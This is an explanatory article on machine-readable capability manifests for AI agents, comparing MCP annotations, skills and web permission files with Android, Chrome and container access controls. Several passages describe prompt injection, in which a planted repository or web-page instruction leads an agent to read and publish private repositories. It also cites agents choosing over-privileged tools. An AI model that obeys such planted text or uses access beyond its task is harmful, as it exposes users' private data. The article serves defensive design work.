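# Machine-readable capability manifests for AI agents

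## What a capability manifest is

A capability manifest is a machine-readable file in which whoever releases a program (its publisher) lists the kinds of access they want the program to have. The entries name things outside the program, such as folders to read, network hosts to contact, credentials to hold, and commands to run. Every Android app, for example, ships with a manifest that includes its permissions. During 2026 several research groups proposed the same kind of file for AI agents and for the add-ons that agents load. A company that sells an agent is called its vendor.

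### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a model combined with tools, credentials and an objective, which chooses its own actions to pursue that objective. The model writes out a call to a tool, such as one that reads a file. A surrounding program, called the host, carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model works from. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. Because the calls pass through the host, it can approve or refuse them.

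Many tools connect to the host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic open-sourced in November 2024. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls it the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, such as operations on a database or on the code-hosting site GitHub, and it can run on the user's own machine or elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles the user's authorization decisions, while each server receives only the context it needs. The server is still a separate program that may hold its own credentials, and the host does not remove them by refusing a tool call.

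A skill is simpler. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder containing a SKILL.md file with some metadata and written instructions. The publisher may add scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads the folder when a task requires it and follows the instructions, typically using the access it already has.

A conventional program follows paths that its developer wrote, so a reviewer can often confirm before installation that a calculator app, for example, has no code that opens the contact list. Reviewing an agent's code reveals much less about what it will access, because the same code serves very different tasks. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarize the open issues of one repository (a project's store of code and its history), the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository. If the user then asks it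 to fix a failing build, it needs to write code, and the next request may involve another repository.

The text an agent reads can also change what it does. The same paper describes an attack in which a malicious instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them, with no need to alter the agent's code. Even without an attacker, agents sometimes choose tools with more privileges than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough.

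The usual answer in computer security is least privilege, the rule that software should have only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975, and *SkillScope* (2026) adapts it to skills by tying the limit to the user's current request. In its example, a skill for analyzing repositories can take an action that is proper under one request but excessive under another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise defines least privilege for agents as the minimum access needed for the current task, adjusted as the task changes.

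That is a hard standard for a file to meet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates five levels at which someone has to apply the rule:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step requires the chosen tool
- which object, recipient, path or amount goes into the call
- how much of the output returns to the model
- how much authority a sub-agent receives

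A publisher writes the manifest before any user has set a task. The manifest can control which tools are visible and restrict some arguments, such as host names. The publisher can't know what each step will require, so the host has to determine that while the agent runs.

### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is fairly confusing here because AI developers already use it in two other ways. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses "model capabilities" to mean what a model can do, such as write working code. In MCP, capabilities are features that two programs negotiate. With each request, the client (the part of the host that talks to one server) lists the protocol features it supports, and a server must advertise a tools capability before anyone can call its tools. The tools capability doesn't specify which files the server can open.

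From here on, "capability" means only access to something outside the model, which is the meaning that matters for manifests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a typical list: reading and writing files, running shell commands, using the network, sending messages, reading credentials and invoking other tools. An agent can have capabilities in the other senses without this access. For example, its model may be excellent at writing database queries and its server may advertise tools, even though the agent can't access any database.

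*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a capability manifest for an MCP server that works with files. The manifest includes the server's name and version, the operations it offers, the permissions it requests and the scope of each, a time limit on those permissions, and a cryptographic signature that ties the file to its publisher. The sketch is an illustration that nobody has tested in production, but its parts are a reasonable guide to what such a file has to do.

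### Declared, granted, reachable, needed and used access

Whether a file lists a type of access doesn't change whether a program has it. Five sets keep listed access separate from actual access, and each contains pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "read" and "this repository."

- Declared access, $D$, is what the manifest lists.
- Granted access, $G$, is what the host approves, on its own or by asking the user.
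- Reachable access, $R$, is what the software can in fact touch. Parkinson and colleagues call this effective authority, and they count everything the agent can bring about at a given moment, including through a credential or a tool server within its reach.
- Needed access, $N$, is what the task requires.
- Used access, $U$, is what the software touched in observed runs.

How these sets relate depends on what the host does with the declaration. A declaration works as a request when it gives nothing until a host or user approves it, and when it also caps what they can approve. If the host enforces requests completely, then

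$$U \subseteq R \subseteq G \subseteq D.$$

Granted access stays within declared access because the host can approve only what the publisher requested. Reachable access stays within granted access because the host blocks everything else. Used access stays within reachable access by definition.

Needed access $N$ has no fixed place in this chain. The task succeeds only if $N \subseteq R$, and least privilege requires $R = N$. Over-declaration means listing access the task does not need (the part of $D$ outside $N$). Under-declaration means leaving out access the software can use (the part of $R$ outside $D$). Complete enforcement makes under-declaration impossible because the software cannot use access the manifest omits. If the manifest omits needed access, the software breaks and the publisher probably hears about it quickly, but an unnecessary line causes no failure.

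When nothing enforces the declaration, only $U \subseteq R$ is guaranteed. The host may grant more than the publisher listed, or never open the file. Reachable access then depends on the user account the software runs under and the credentials it can reach. The declaration is only a hint, like the annotations that MCP servers attach to their tools. Even $U \subseteq R$ holds only when both sets cover the same period, because last month's log can include access through a token that the user has since revoked.

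### A running example

Suppose a publisher releases an agent that moves a project to the current version of some software library. The agent reads the project's repository, consults the library's documentation website, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. In a made-up syntax, its manifest could be:

```json
{ "agent": "library-upgrader", "version": "1.0",
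  "repositories": "one, chosen by the user",
  "contents": "read and write",
  "pull_requests": "read and write",
  "network_hosts": ["docs.library.example"],
  "shell": "any command" }
```

The publisher cannot know which repository the user has in mind, so the manifest leaves that open. The user picks one and refuses the shell line, which is sensible, because a shell command could read files and contact hosts that no other line mentions. The user also gives the host a GitHub access token limited to the chosen repository, and the host enforces the rest. After one successful run the five sets look like this:

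| Access | Declared | Granted | Reachable | Needed | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chosen repository | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Push a new branch to it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open a pull request | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fetch pages from the documentation site | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change files on the main branch | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Run shell commands | yes | no | no | no | no |
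| Read or change the user's other repositories | no | no | no | no | no |

Although the chain holds in every row, the agent can still do more than its task needs. It has to push a new branch (a separate line of work) before opening a pull request, which requires write access to the repository's contents. GitHub's fine-grained tokens set each permission to no access, read, or read and write (GitHub, 2022), so this access also covers the main branch unless the maintainers have protected it.

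If the user instead hands over a classic GitHub token, the older kind, with the broad "repo" scope, the token gives access to every repository the user can access and does not have to expire. By Parkinson and colleagues' count, it makes about 40 tools available through GitHub's MCP server, 16 of which can write. The host has still approved only one repository, but if nothing else restricts the agent, the last row of the table now has a "yes" under "reachable." An instruction hidden in a web page could then lead the agent to use that access, which would put a "yes" under "used" as well. The manifest is the same, so someone who read only the manifest would see no difference between the two set-ups.

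### Publishers, operators and websites

The publisher supplies the manifest in the example. The operator, meaning the person or organization that runs the agent, has a separate policy that sets out what any agent may do in the operator's environment, whatever a publisher has requested. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission framework for skills, separates the two. A skill manifest lists the capabilities a skill may require, and a workspace baseline policy sets the default permissions that every session starts with. A session can therefore hold default access that no manifest lists, so $G \subseteq D$ covers only what the host approved in response to the manifest.

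An operator's policy can also include rules that no single publisher could write. In a scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose but have not yet tested, the agent's owner sets an envelope, the most the agent may ever hold, and the organization's security team sets a ceiling of forbidden combinations. One such ceiling bars any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends data out or changes something. If the repository is private and the operator treats the documentation site as untrusted, the library upgrader would violate this ceiling by reading both and opening a pull request, even though each of those lines in the manifest looks modest.

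Websites have also begun to publish rules for agents. These cover every agent that visits a site, whereas a publisher's manifest covers everything that one program requests access to. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, January 2026) proposed one such format, agent-permissions.json. It is modeled on robots.txt, the text file that websites have used since 1994 to tell search crawlers which pages to leave alone. The site owner places the file at a standard address on the site, or has a particular page link to a different one.

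The file has four top-level fields. One holds metadata such as the schema version. Another holds resource rules. Each rule pairs an action (reading, clicking, submitting a form) with a selector for elements of the page, and marks the pair as allowed or not. A rule can also set a rate limit or require human confirmation, so a site could let agents click its "Post" button at most ten times an hour. A third field, for action guidelines, holds instructions in ordinary language, such as requiring an agent that creates an account to add "_bot" to the username. The fourth points to APIs that the site owner would prefer agents to use. The owner of the documentation site in the running example could let agents read every page, limit how fast they follow links, and forbid them from submitting the feedback form.

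The format does not force agents to comply. Marro and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement, arguing that many small sites could not run it and that the major search engines have honored robots.txt voluntarily. They concede that scrapers often ignore robots.txt, so they are relying on agents whose developers want to avoid being blocked. A willing host can enforce the resource rules with the team's software library, which can check each click against the file before the browser carries it out. The ordinary-language guidelines go into the model's prompt, and the model may not follow them. A hostile site could also use these guidelines to insert malicious instructions, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text.

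The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, adds a sign-in. Its backers include Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, as Dina (2026) reported on October 6 in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. A company publishes a file named poppy.json, and the user signs in on the company's own page and chooses there what the agent may do. According to Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, the company then enforces those choices on each page the agent visits, which agent-permissions.json does not attempt. The October draft let the user choose between allowing the agent to view and allowing it to make changes. In a sample file for version 1.0, from mid-November, the company names finer scopes, such as seeing orders and changing them, and marks the changes as irreversible. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol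 1.0 공개*, checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on November 17 and found that all four still served version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for 1.0 cannot use.

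## How phone apps, browser extensions and containers declare or limit access

The agent formats described so far mostly date from 2026, but phones, browsers and servers have controlled programs with similar files for a decade or more. An Android app or a Chrome extension comes with its publisher's list of the access it requests. On a server, the person who runs the program usually writes the rules, often without a list from the publisher.

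### Android apps

Android runs every app in a sandbox, where the app can use its own files and not much else. According to AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of a guide by Android's platform engineers, the system usually gives each app its own user ID. To get something outside the sandbox, the app has to call another program, typically a system service, which checks whether that user ID has the right permission. The service does the checking because the engineers assume they can't trust any app's code.

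To hold a permission, an app first needs a line in its manifest. Google gives this example for an app that uses the camera:

```xml
<manifest ...>
  <uses-permission android:name="android.permission.CAMERA"/>
  <application ...> ... </application>
</manifest>
```

Each permission line in an Android app's manifest contains the permission's name and, optionally, the newest version of Android it applies to. For example, an app that displays photos its users took inside it can limit the permission to read shared storage to Android 9 and older, because later versions let it open those photos without the permission. The publisher can't use the line to specify which photos or contacts the app wants.

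The publisher also has no control over how hard a permission is to get. Whoever defines the permission, usually Google, assigns it a protection level, and the level determines what the system does with a request. Google's *Permissions on Android* describes four main types:

- Normal permissions carry little risk, such as changing the wallpaper. The system grants them at installation without asking the user.
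- Dangerous permissions give access to private data or more control over the device, such as reading the calendar. The user has to approve them.
- Signature permissions go only to apps whose signing certificate matches that of the app or operating system that defined the permission. The system compares the certificates and doesn't ask the user.
- Special permissions cover particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps. The user turns them on in a separate part of the settings.

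Android 6.0, released in 2015, changed when users approve dangerous permissions. On earlier versions, as Google explains, users approved them when they installed or updated an app, so someone who objected to one permission could refuse it only by refusing the whole app. Since 6.0, the app has to ask for them while it is running. The publisher still lists them in the manifest, but the listing now only allows the app to ask.

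Google's *Request runtime permissions* describes how an app should ask for access. For example, a messaging app that can send voice messages should wait until the user presses the record button, then check whether it already has the microphone permission. If it doesn't, it asks the system to show a prompt. If the user refuses, the app should keep working without that feature. The user can change the decision later in the settings.

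Before 2015, installing an ordinary app granted it all the normal and dangerous permissions it declared, so granted access $G$ equaled declared access $D$ for those permissions. Now $G$ starts with the normal permissions and grows as the user approves others, but it never exceeds $D$.

The user doesn't decide every grant individually. Android sorts permissions into groups, and AICP's guide explains that once an app holds one permission in a group, the system grants the others on request without a new prompt. Access to SMS and call logs also requires the installer (such as the Google Play store) to put the app on an allowlist, which the user can't do by hand. However, the phone's default dialer app can receive access to contacts, SMS and the microphone without a prompt.

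If the publisher leaves a permission out of the manifest, the app can't obtain it. If the app calls the protected service anyway, it usually gets a SecurityException, an error that stops the app unless its code handles it. X-Team's tutorial *Android Runtime Permissions* demonstrates this with a text-messaging app whose manifest didn't list the SEND_SMS permission. Pressing the app's send button crashed it with an error that named the missing permission.

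The chain $U \subseteq R \subseteq G \subseteq D$ requires this kind of enforcement. It rules out under-declaration, but only for access that Android protects with a permission. Google points out that an app can take photos without declaring any permission by using the phone's camera app, so an app whose manifest lacks the camera line may still receive pictures.

Android attaches permissions to an app's user ID, so all the code in the app shares them. If the user lets a weather app read the phone's location, an advertising library built into the app can read it too. Skills create much the same problem for agents.

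An Android version of the library upgrader would need only one line, for the INTERNET permission. Android grants this permission at install without a prompt, and it covers the documentation site and every other server. AICP's guide mentions that the line makes it easy to list all the apps that can send data to the internet, but the list doesn't include destinations. The app could keep its GitHub token and its copy of the repository in its own sandbox without a permission. Android can't distinguish between reading the chosen repository, changing its main branch and reading the user's other repositories, because all three are web requests to GitHub.

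The shell line would be less worrying on Android than on a laptop, because any command an app runs has the app's user ID and so gets no more access to the phone than the app already has. The command could still send the repository anywhere.

### Apple's entitlements and purpose strings

Apple splits the declaration between an app's entitlements and a signed file called a provisioning profile. Apple's *Entitlements* defines an entitlement as a right or privilege that gives a program particular capabilities. The developer embeds entitlements in the app's code signature, and on iPhones Apple must also authorize them through the profile. Apple's technical note *TN3125* explains that the profile contains an allowlist, which must include every entitlement the app claims but may include others. The App Store checks this before distributing an app.

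The second part is the purpose string, a short text in which the developer explains why the app wants the camera, the contacts or another protected resource. According to Apple's *Protected resources*, the system displays this text in its permission prompt. Android's prompt names the permission and leaves any explanation to the app. In *Resolving the Privacy-Sensitive Data App Rejection* (2016), Apple warned that an app trying to use such data without a purpose string "will exit." Although the operating system can detect a missing string, it can't check whether the stated reason is true.

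The Mac is more permissive, since a developer doesn't need Apple's authorization to claim the entitlements that configure the app sandbox. Apple's *Security entitlements* lists one that lets an app read and write files that the user has selected in an Open or Save dialog. This suits the library upgrader's project folder, which "the user chooses", because choosing the folder grants access and the publisher needn't know its name. Another entitlement allows outgoing network connections through a single yes-or-no value. It is as broad as Android's INTERNET permission and has the same problem.

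### Chrome extensions

A Chrome extension is a small program that adds functions to the browser, often by reading or changing the pages a user visits. Its publisher declares access in a file named manifest.json. With the fields that Google documents, a made-up extension for saving recipes could declare:

```json
{ "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.0",
  "host_permissions": ["https://recipes.example/*"],
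  "optional_host_permissions": ["http://*/*", "https://*/*"],
  "permissions": ["storage", "activeTab"],
  "optional_permissions": ["bookmarks"] }
```

Most entries under "permissions" are API permissions, each of which gives the extension access to a set of browser functions, such as saving data or adding items to the right-click menu. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that these entries determine what the browser exposes to the extension. The functions of an undeclared API are therefore generally unavailable. Some permissions produce a warning that the user must accept. For example, Google lists the warning "Read your accessibility settings" for an extension that requests access to them. The storage permission produces no warning, because Chromium's developers consider it relatively harmless.

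Host permissions cover websites. ("Host" here means a network host, not the program that runs an agent.) On a matching site, an extension can send requests, read the titles and addresses of open tabs, insert scripts into pages, monitor network traffic and access cookies. Several of these also require an API permission, so what one entry allows depends on the others. For example, the "cookies" permission covers only one site's cookies when combined with that single site, but when combined with a pattern for all sites, it covers the login cookies of nearly every account the user has open in the browser.

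In these patterns, an asterisk stands for any text. In the example, `https://recipes.example/*` covers one site, while `https://*/*` covers every site with an https address, which is now nearly the whole web. Chromium's rules for keeping warnings few treat a broad pattern as containing the narrower ones, so an extension with access to all google.com sites gets no more access by also listing one of them. The number of entries is a poor guide to how much access an extension has, because an extension that lists ten individual sites has far less access than one that lists only `https://*/*`.

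Reading only the "host_permissions" field can also mislead. A separate field lets the publisher insert scripts into matching pages without a host permission. The "tabs" permission gives an extension the addresses of open tabs. Google's documentation says the debugger API, which can interact with the browser extensively, doesn't require host permissions either. A program that compares manifests has to account for all of these, since a person skimming a manifest would probably miss some of them.

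Optional permissions work much like Android's run-time permissions. The publisher declares them in their own fields, and the extension asks for them when the user turns on a feature that needs them. Google lists better security among the advantages, because the extension runs with fewer permissions. In the example above, every website is optional. The extension can ask for one site at a time, so it may declare the whole web but end up with access to only two sites. A very broad $D$ does little damage as long as users approve sites individually.

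The "activeTab" permission goes further by tying access to the user's actions. Google illustrates it with an extension that saves parts of web pages. Without activeTab, the extension would need permanent access to every website in case the user wanted to save something. With it, the extension gets access to the current tab when the user clicks its icon, chooses its menu item, presses its keyboard shortcut or accepts its suggestion in the address bar. The access ends when the user closes the tab or goes to a different site. An attacker who took over the extension would have to wait for the user to invoke it, and would reach only that tab.

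Chrome shows no installation warning for activeTab, which gives publishers a reason to prefer it. Of the phone and browser mechanisms described here, activeTab comes closest to granting access per task, as least privilege for agents requires. But it doesn't limit what the extension does on the page. Google's sample extension uses two manifest entries, "activeTab" and "scripting", to turn the page red, and the same entries would let an extension copy all the page's text.

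If the library upgrader were an extension, it could declare the documentation site precisely, with `https://docs.library.example/*`. But the publisher couldn't restrict it to one GitHub repository, because Chrome ignores everything after the site's name in a host permission, and `https://github.com/*` covers every repository. The extension would also work inside the user's logged-in session, so giving it a limited GitHub token wouldn't restrict what it could do through the page.

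activeTab only partly solves this. The user could open the chosen repository and click the extension's icon, but Google's documentation notes that access continues when the user moves from one page to another on the same site. All of the user's repositories are on github.com. A script that the extension inserts into the first repository's page could request pages from the others with the user's login, and Chrome would treat these as requests within one site. The last row of the running example's table, access to the user's other repositories, would have a "yes" under "reachable."

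The shell line has no direct equivalent in Chrome's manifest, because an extension can't run shell commands by itself. The user would have to install a separate program, and the extension would need another permission to exchange messages with it. Chrome's manifest doesn't limit what that program does, and an agent host connected to a local MCP server is in the same position.

### Containers

Servers often run programs in containers. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, runs a container as one or more ordinary processes with a separate view of files, network connections and other processes. The publisher distributes the program as an image, which packages it with the files it needs. An image doesn't normally list the access the program requires. It can note the network ports the program listens on, but this is only a hint and doesn't open them.

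Containers on a machine normally share one kernel, and the programs in them use system calls to the kernel for operations such as opening a file. A flaw in how the kernel handles one call may let a program break out of its container. The rules for containers therefore mostly concern the kernel, and three mechanisms enforce most of them.

The first mechanism, Linux capabilities, gives the word "capability" a fourth meaning. The Linux administrator account, root, could traditionally do anything. Linux now divides root's power into about 40 named parts. For example, SYS_TIME lets a program set the clock, and NET_BIND_SERVICE lets it listen on low-numbered network ports. These are much narrower than capabilities in the sense of access to something outside a model. A program with no Linux capabilities can still read every file that its user account can read and send the contents to any server.

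Seccomp, the second mechanism, filters system calls. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, applies a default filter that refuses every call except those on a list. Docker says that this blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, and that a blocked call returns a permission error. A filter cut down to a few calls, too few for most real programs, would look like this:

```json
{ "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
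  "syscalls": [
    { "names": ["read", "write", "openat", "connect"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW" } ] }
```

The first line blocks calls by default, and the rest lists the exceptions. Many of the calls that Docker blocks also require a Linux capability that containers usually lack. For example, attaching a new file system requires SYS_ADMIN, so if an operator mistakenly starts a container without the filter, the container still normally can't attach one. But if the operator mistakenly grants SYS_ADMIN, Docker's default filter doesn't prevent this, because it allows the call for containers with that capability.

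A filter can also allow a call but refuse certain arguments. Docker's default filter now blocks programs from opening a socket (a communication channel) to the kernel's cryptographic functions, because a vulnerability, CVE-2026-31431, let programs in a container gain extra privileges that way. Operators who use the updated filter get this protection for every image they run, without any work by the images' publishers. A publisher's manifest couldn't have offered the same protection, since publishers had no reason to mention a kernel function their programs never use.

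Seccomp can check only the numbers a program passes in a system call. File paths and network addresses are stored elsewhere in the program's memory, where the filter can't read them. So an operator can use seccomp to block all outgoing connections, but not to limit them to one documentation site.

The third mechanism is either AppArmor or SELinux, both of which can control access to individual files. An AppArmor profile lists paths and what a program may do with each. For example, the line `/workspace/** rw,` lets the program read and write everything under `/workspace`. SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its policy defines which labels may interact. A container process typically has the label `container_t`, which lets it use files labeled for containers but not the machine's other files. Operators don't normally use either system to restrict a program to particular websites.

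The operator chooses these settings when starting the container, without changing the image. With Docker, one command-line option can replace the default seccomp filter with a filter from another file, or remove it if set to "unconfined".

### The three Kubernetes levels

Organizations that run many containers often use Kubernetes, which starts them across a group of machines. It runs containers in pods, each of which contains one or more containers, and a team describes each pod in a file also called a manifest. The part of this file called the security context contains the settings just described. A container in a tightly restricted pod might have:

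```yaml
securityContext:
  runAsNonRoot: true
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
```

Here the program can't run as root or gain privileges later, has no Linux capabilities, and uses the container runtime's default seccomp filter.

A team could write much looser settings, so the operator of the whole system can set a maximum. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels. Privileged has no restrictions and is for trusted system software. Baseline blocks known ways of gaining extra privileges. A pod at this level can't directly use the underlying machine's network or open its folders, and it can add only 13 named Linux capabilities. Restricted adds the requirements in the example above to Baseline's rules, except that a container may add back NET_BIND_SERVICE. It also limits the types of storage a pod can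 use.

The operator assigns a level by putting a label on a namespace, which is a named section of the system. The label for the strictest level is `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=restricted`, according to the security company Trend Micro. When someone tries to create a pod in that namespace, Kubernetes checks the pod's manifest against the level and admits or denies the pod. If even one container doesn't meet the level, Kubernetes denies the whole pod. If the label has "warn" in place of "enforce", Kubernetes gives a warning but lets the pod start.

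The Baseline policy forbids a pod from explicitly turning seccomp off but accepts a manifest that doesn't mention seccomp. According to the documentation for Kubernetes 1.34, the system then runs the container with no seccomp filter unless the operator has changed that default. A pod can therefore pass Baseline and run with less protection than Docker gives the same image by default. The Restricted policy prevents this by requiring the manifest to name a filter.

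The same manifest can also have different effects on different operating systems. Kubernetes supports Windows as well as Linux, but many security context settings do nothing on Windows. The Restricted level therefore drops its rules on seccomp, Linux capabilities and privilege escalation for Windows pods.

For the library upgrader, a pod at the Restricted level would protect the operator's machine well. The agent could work on a copy of the chosen repository in temporary storage and couldn't open the operator's other folders. None of the three levels would deny the shell line, though. Seccomp wouldn't help much, because starting a shell requires the same system call as starting git, which the agent uses to push its branch. An AppArmor profile could allow git and deny the shell by path. A shell command inside the pod could read few files but could still use the network.

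GitHub is again the larger problem, because the Restricted level expressly permits the type of storage that Kubernetes uses to deliver passwords and tokens to a pod. An operator could put a classic GitHub token there, with access to every repository the user can reach, and the pod would still pass. The kernel can't distinguish pushing a branch to the chosen repository from reading a private one, since both are encrypted traffic to GitHub. Only GitHub can tell them apart, and only the token's own permissions would stop the agent.

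### Requests and limits

Android apps and Chrome extensions request access in their manifests. Operators limit access with seccomp filters or Pod Security levels, which they can set without knowing anything about a particular program.

If $L$ is the access that the operator's rules allow, a container whose publisher declared nothing satisfies only

$$R \subseteq L,$$

and this holds only for operations that the kernel controls. With no $D$, a reviewer can't ask whether the publisher over-declared. The program may still have access it doesn't need, namely the part of $R$ outside $N$, but nobody has written down what it needs. This excess will often be large, because one set of rules has to work for many programs. Docker calls its default filter "moderately protective" and gives compatibility with a wide range of applications as the other aim.

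A pod manifest can both limit and request access. A team can use its security context to give up privileges, as in the example above, or to request an additional Linux capability. The Pod Security level limits what the team can request. Kubernetes accepts or rejects the whole request, so it starts the pod only if the level allows everything requested ($D \subseteq L$). By contrast, an Android user can refuse an app access to the microphone and still use the rest of the app.

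On phones, too, Apple's allowlist caps the entitlements a developer can claim, and Android's installer can withhold SMS access regardless of what the user wants. Companies that manage their employees' browsers can also deny extensions particular permissions and block them from particular sites. Still, the process starts with the publisher's list on phones and in browsers, but usually with the operator's rules on servers.

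There is a good case for using both with agents. The publisher of the library upgrader knows that it needs the documentation site, while an operator would have to discover this by trial and error. No publisher could list an operator's confidential repositories in a manifest, but the operator knows which they are. A host that enforced both files would keep the agent's access within $D \cap L$. The operator could then write fairly general rules and rely on the publisher's list to narrow them for each agent, as long as that list isn't too broad.

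Every copy of an Android app or Chrome extension includes its manifest, so a researcher can download thousands of them and compare their declarations. A container image doesn't include its seccomp filter, which the operator keeps separately. If someone copies the image to another machine, it runs under that machine's rules, so a researcher can't tell from the image how tightly anyone restricts it.

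| | Android apps | Chrome extensions | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The app's publisher | The extension's publisher | Usually the operator, often starting from a default |
| Approver | The system for normal and signature permissions; the user for dangerous and special ones | The user, or Chrome alone where no warning applies | No separate approval with Docker; Kubernetes checks each pod against the operator's level |
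| Time of approval | At installation, or while the app runs for dangerous permissions since Android 6.0 | At installation, at run time for optional permissions, or at each user gesture for activeTab | Before the container starts |
| Granularity | Type of data or device function; all internet hosts together | Browser function and website; all pages of a site together | Linux capability, system call, and file path or label; no website names |
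| Enforcement | The operating system refuses the call | The browser withholds the function or the site | The kernel refuses the operation; Kubernetes can refuse the whole pod |
| Travels with the software? | Yes, inside the app | Yes, inside the extension | Not with the image; a pod manifest is a separate file |

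## What agent tools and skills declare today

The standard declarations for agent tools and skills have less effect than the requests in an Android or Chrome manifest. MCP servers can describe their tools with annotations, which are hints, and a skill can list tools in its `allowed-tools` field, which pre-approves them.

### Hints and pre-approvals

A hint describes a tool's behavior, but nothing enforces it. A host can consider the hint when deciding whether to ask the user about a tool call, or ignore it. If a server labels a tool as read-only, the label doesn't stop the tool from deleting files.

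A pre-approval removes confirmation prompts and restricts nothing else. Let $C$ be the set of tools an agent can call during a session, and let $A$ be the part of $C$ it can call without asking the user. If a publisher pre-approves a list $P$, the host replaces $A$ with

$$A' = A \cup (P \cap C)$$

and leaves $C$ alone. If the same list were a request, the agent could call at most the tools in $C \cap P$.

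The difference is clearest when a publisher lists nothing, or lists too much:

| Declaration | The publisher lists nothing | The publisher lists more than the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The software gets no access | The host may approve too much |
| Hint | Access stays the same, and the host has only its own defaults to go on | Access stays the same, and the user may see extra warnings |
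| Pre-approval | Access stays the same, and the user sees the usual prompts | Access stays the same, and the user sees fewer prompts |

Because a missing hint breaks nothing, a publisher who forgets one may never notice.

### The four MCP annotations

When a host connects to an MCP server, it asks for a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name and a schema for the tool's arguments, usually with a description, and the publisher may add annotations. A made-up server for the library upgrader could offer this tool:

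```json
{ "name": "push_branch",
  "description": "Push a new branch to a repository",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "repository": { "type": "string" },
                    "branch": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["repository", "branch"] },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false,
                   "destructiveHint": false,
                   "idempotentHint": true,
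                   "openWorldHint": true } }
```

Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of data types generated from the July 2026 specification, defines the four fields as follows:

| Field | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not only add things | true |
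| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` only matter when `readOnlyHint` is false, so the four hints have ten meaningful combinations. None of them identifies a file, a network host or a repository, whereas a Chrome host permission names the site. The annotations on `push_branch` could all be accurate and a user still wouldn't know whether the server can reach their private repositories. `openWorldHint` comes closest to describing what a tool can reach, but as the Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out, "external" could mean outside the company network or just outside the user's machine.

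If a tool has no annotations, the host should assume that it makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Each default is the most cautious value for its field, so a careful host can only learn from an annotation that a tool is safer than it had assumed. Setting `destructiveHint` to true, for example, gives that host no new information. It would use annotations mainly to skip checks, which is a problem if they are false.

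The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Each host decides which servers to trust. The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed, so one that a user found online an hour ago may qualify.

### What an untrusted hint is worth

MCP added annotations in its March 2025 revision, after a dispute about whether clients could trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, agreed during the review that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked how they could use it knowing it might be false. Basil Hosmer, who had written the proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the tool's display title. The specification ended up defining every annotation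 as a hint that clients should distrust by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers concede that an untrusted server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee, but argue that annotations are useful when the host has another reason to trust them. For example, a company that runs its own MCP servers can skip prompts for tools marked read-only. A policy engine, a program that applies an operator's rules to each call, can also check annotations against other evidence.

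This is a good answer for a company's own servers but helps little with strangers' servers. The post suggests asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract. If the annotation's value depends on it being true, the maintainers think it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. `readOnlyHint` arguably fails this test, because the post says that skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the client believes the hint. The maintainers acknowledge that treating servers differently according to trust is more a design opportunity than a common feature.

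They also found little use of annotations beyond prompts. No MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or displayed annotations in its approval dialogs. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

### New proposals and the July 2026 specification

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps in production. Another proposed broader annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three proposed one field each: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. Several of the five aimed to help a host notice when a session's tools are riskier together than separately.

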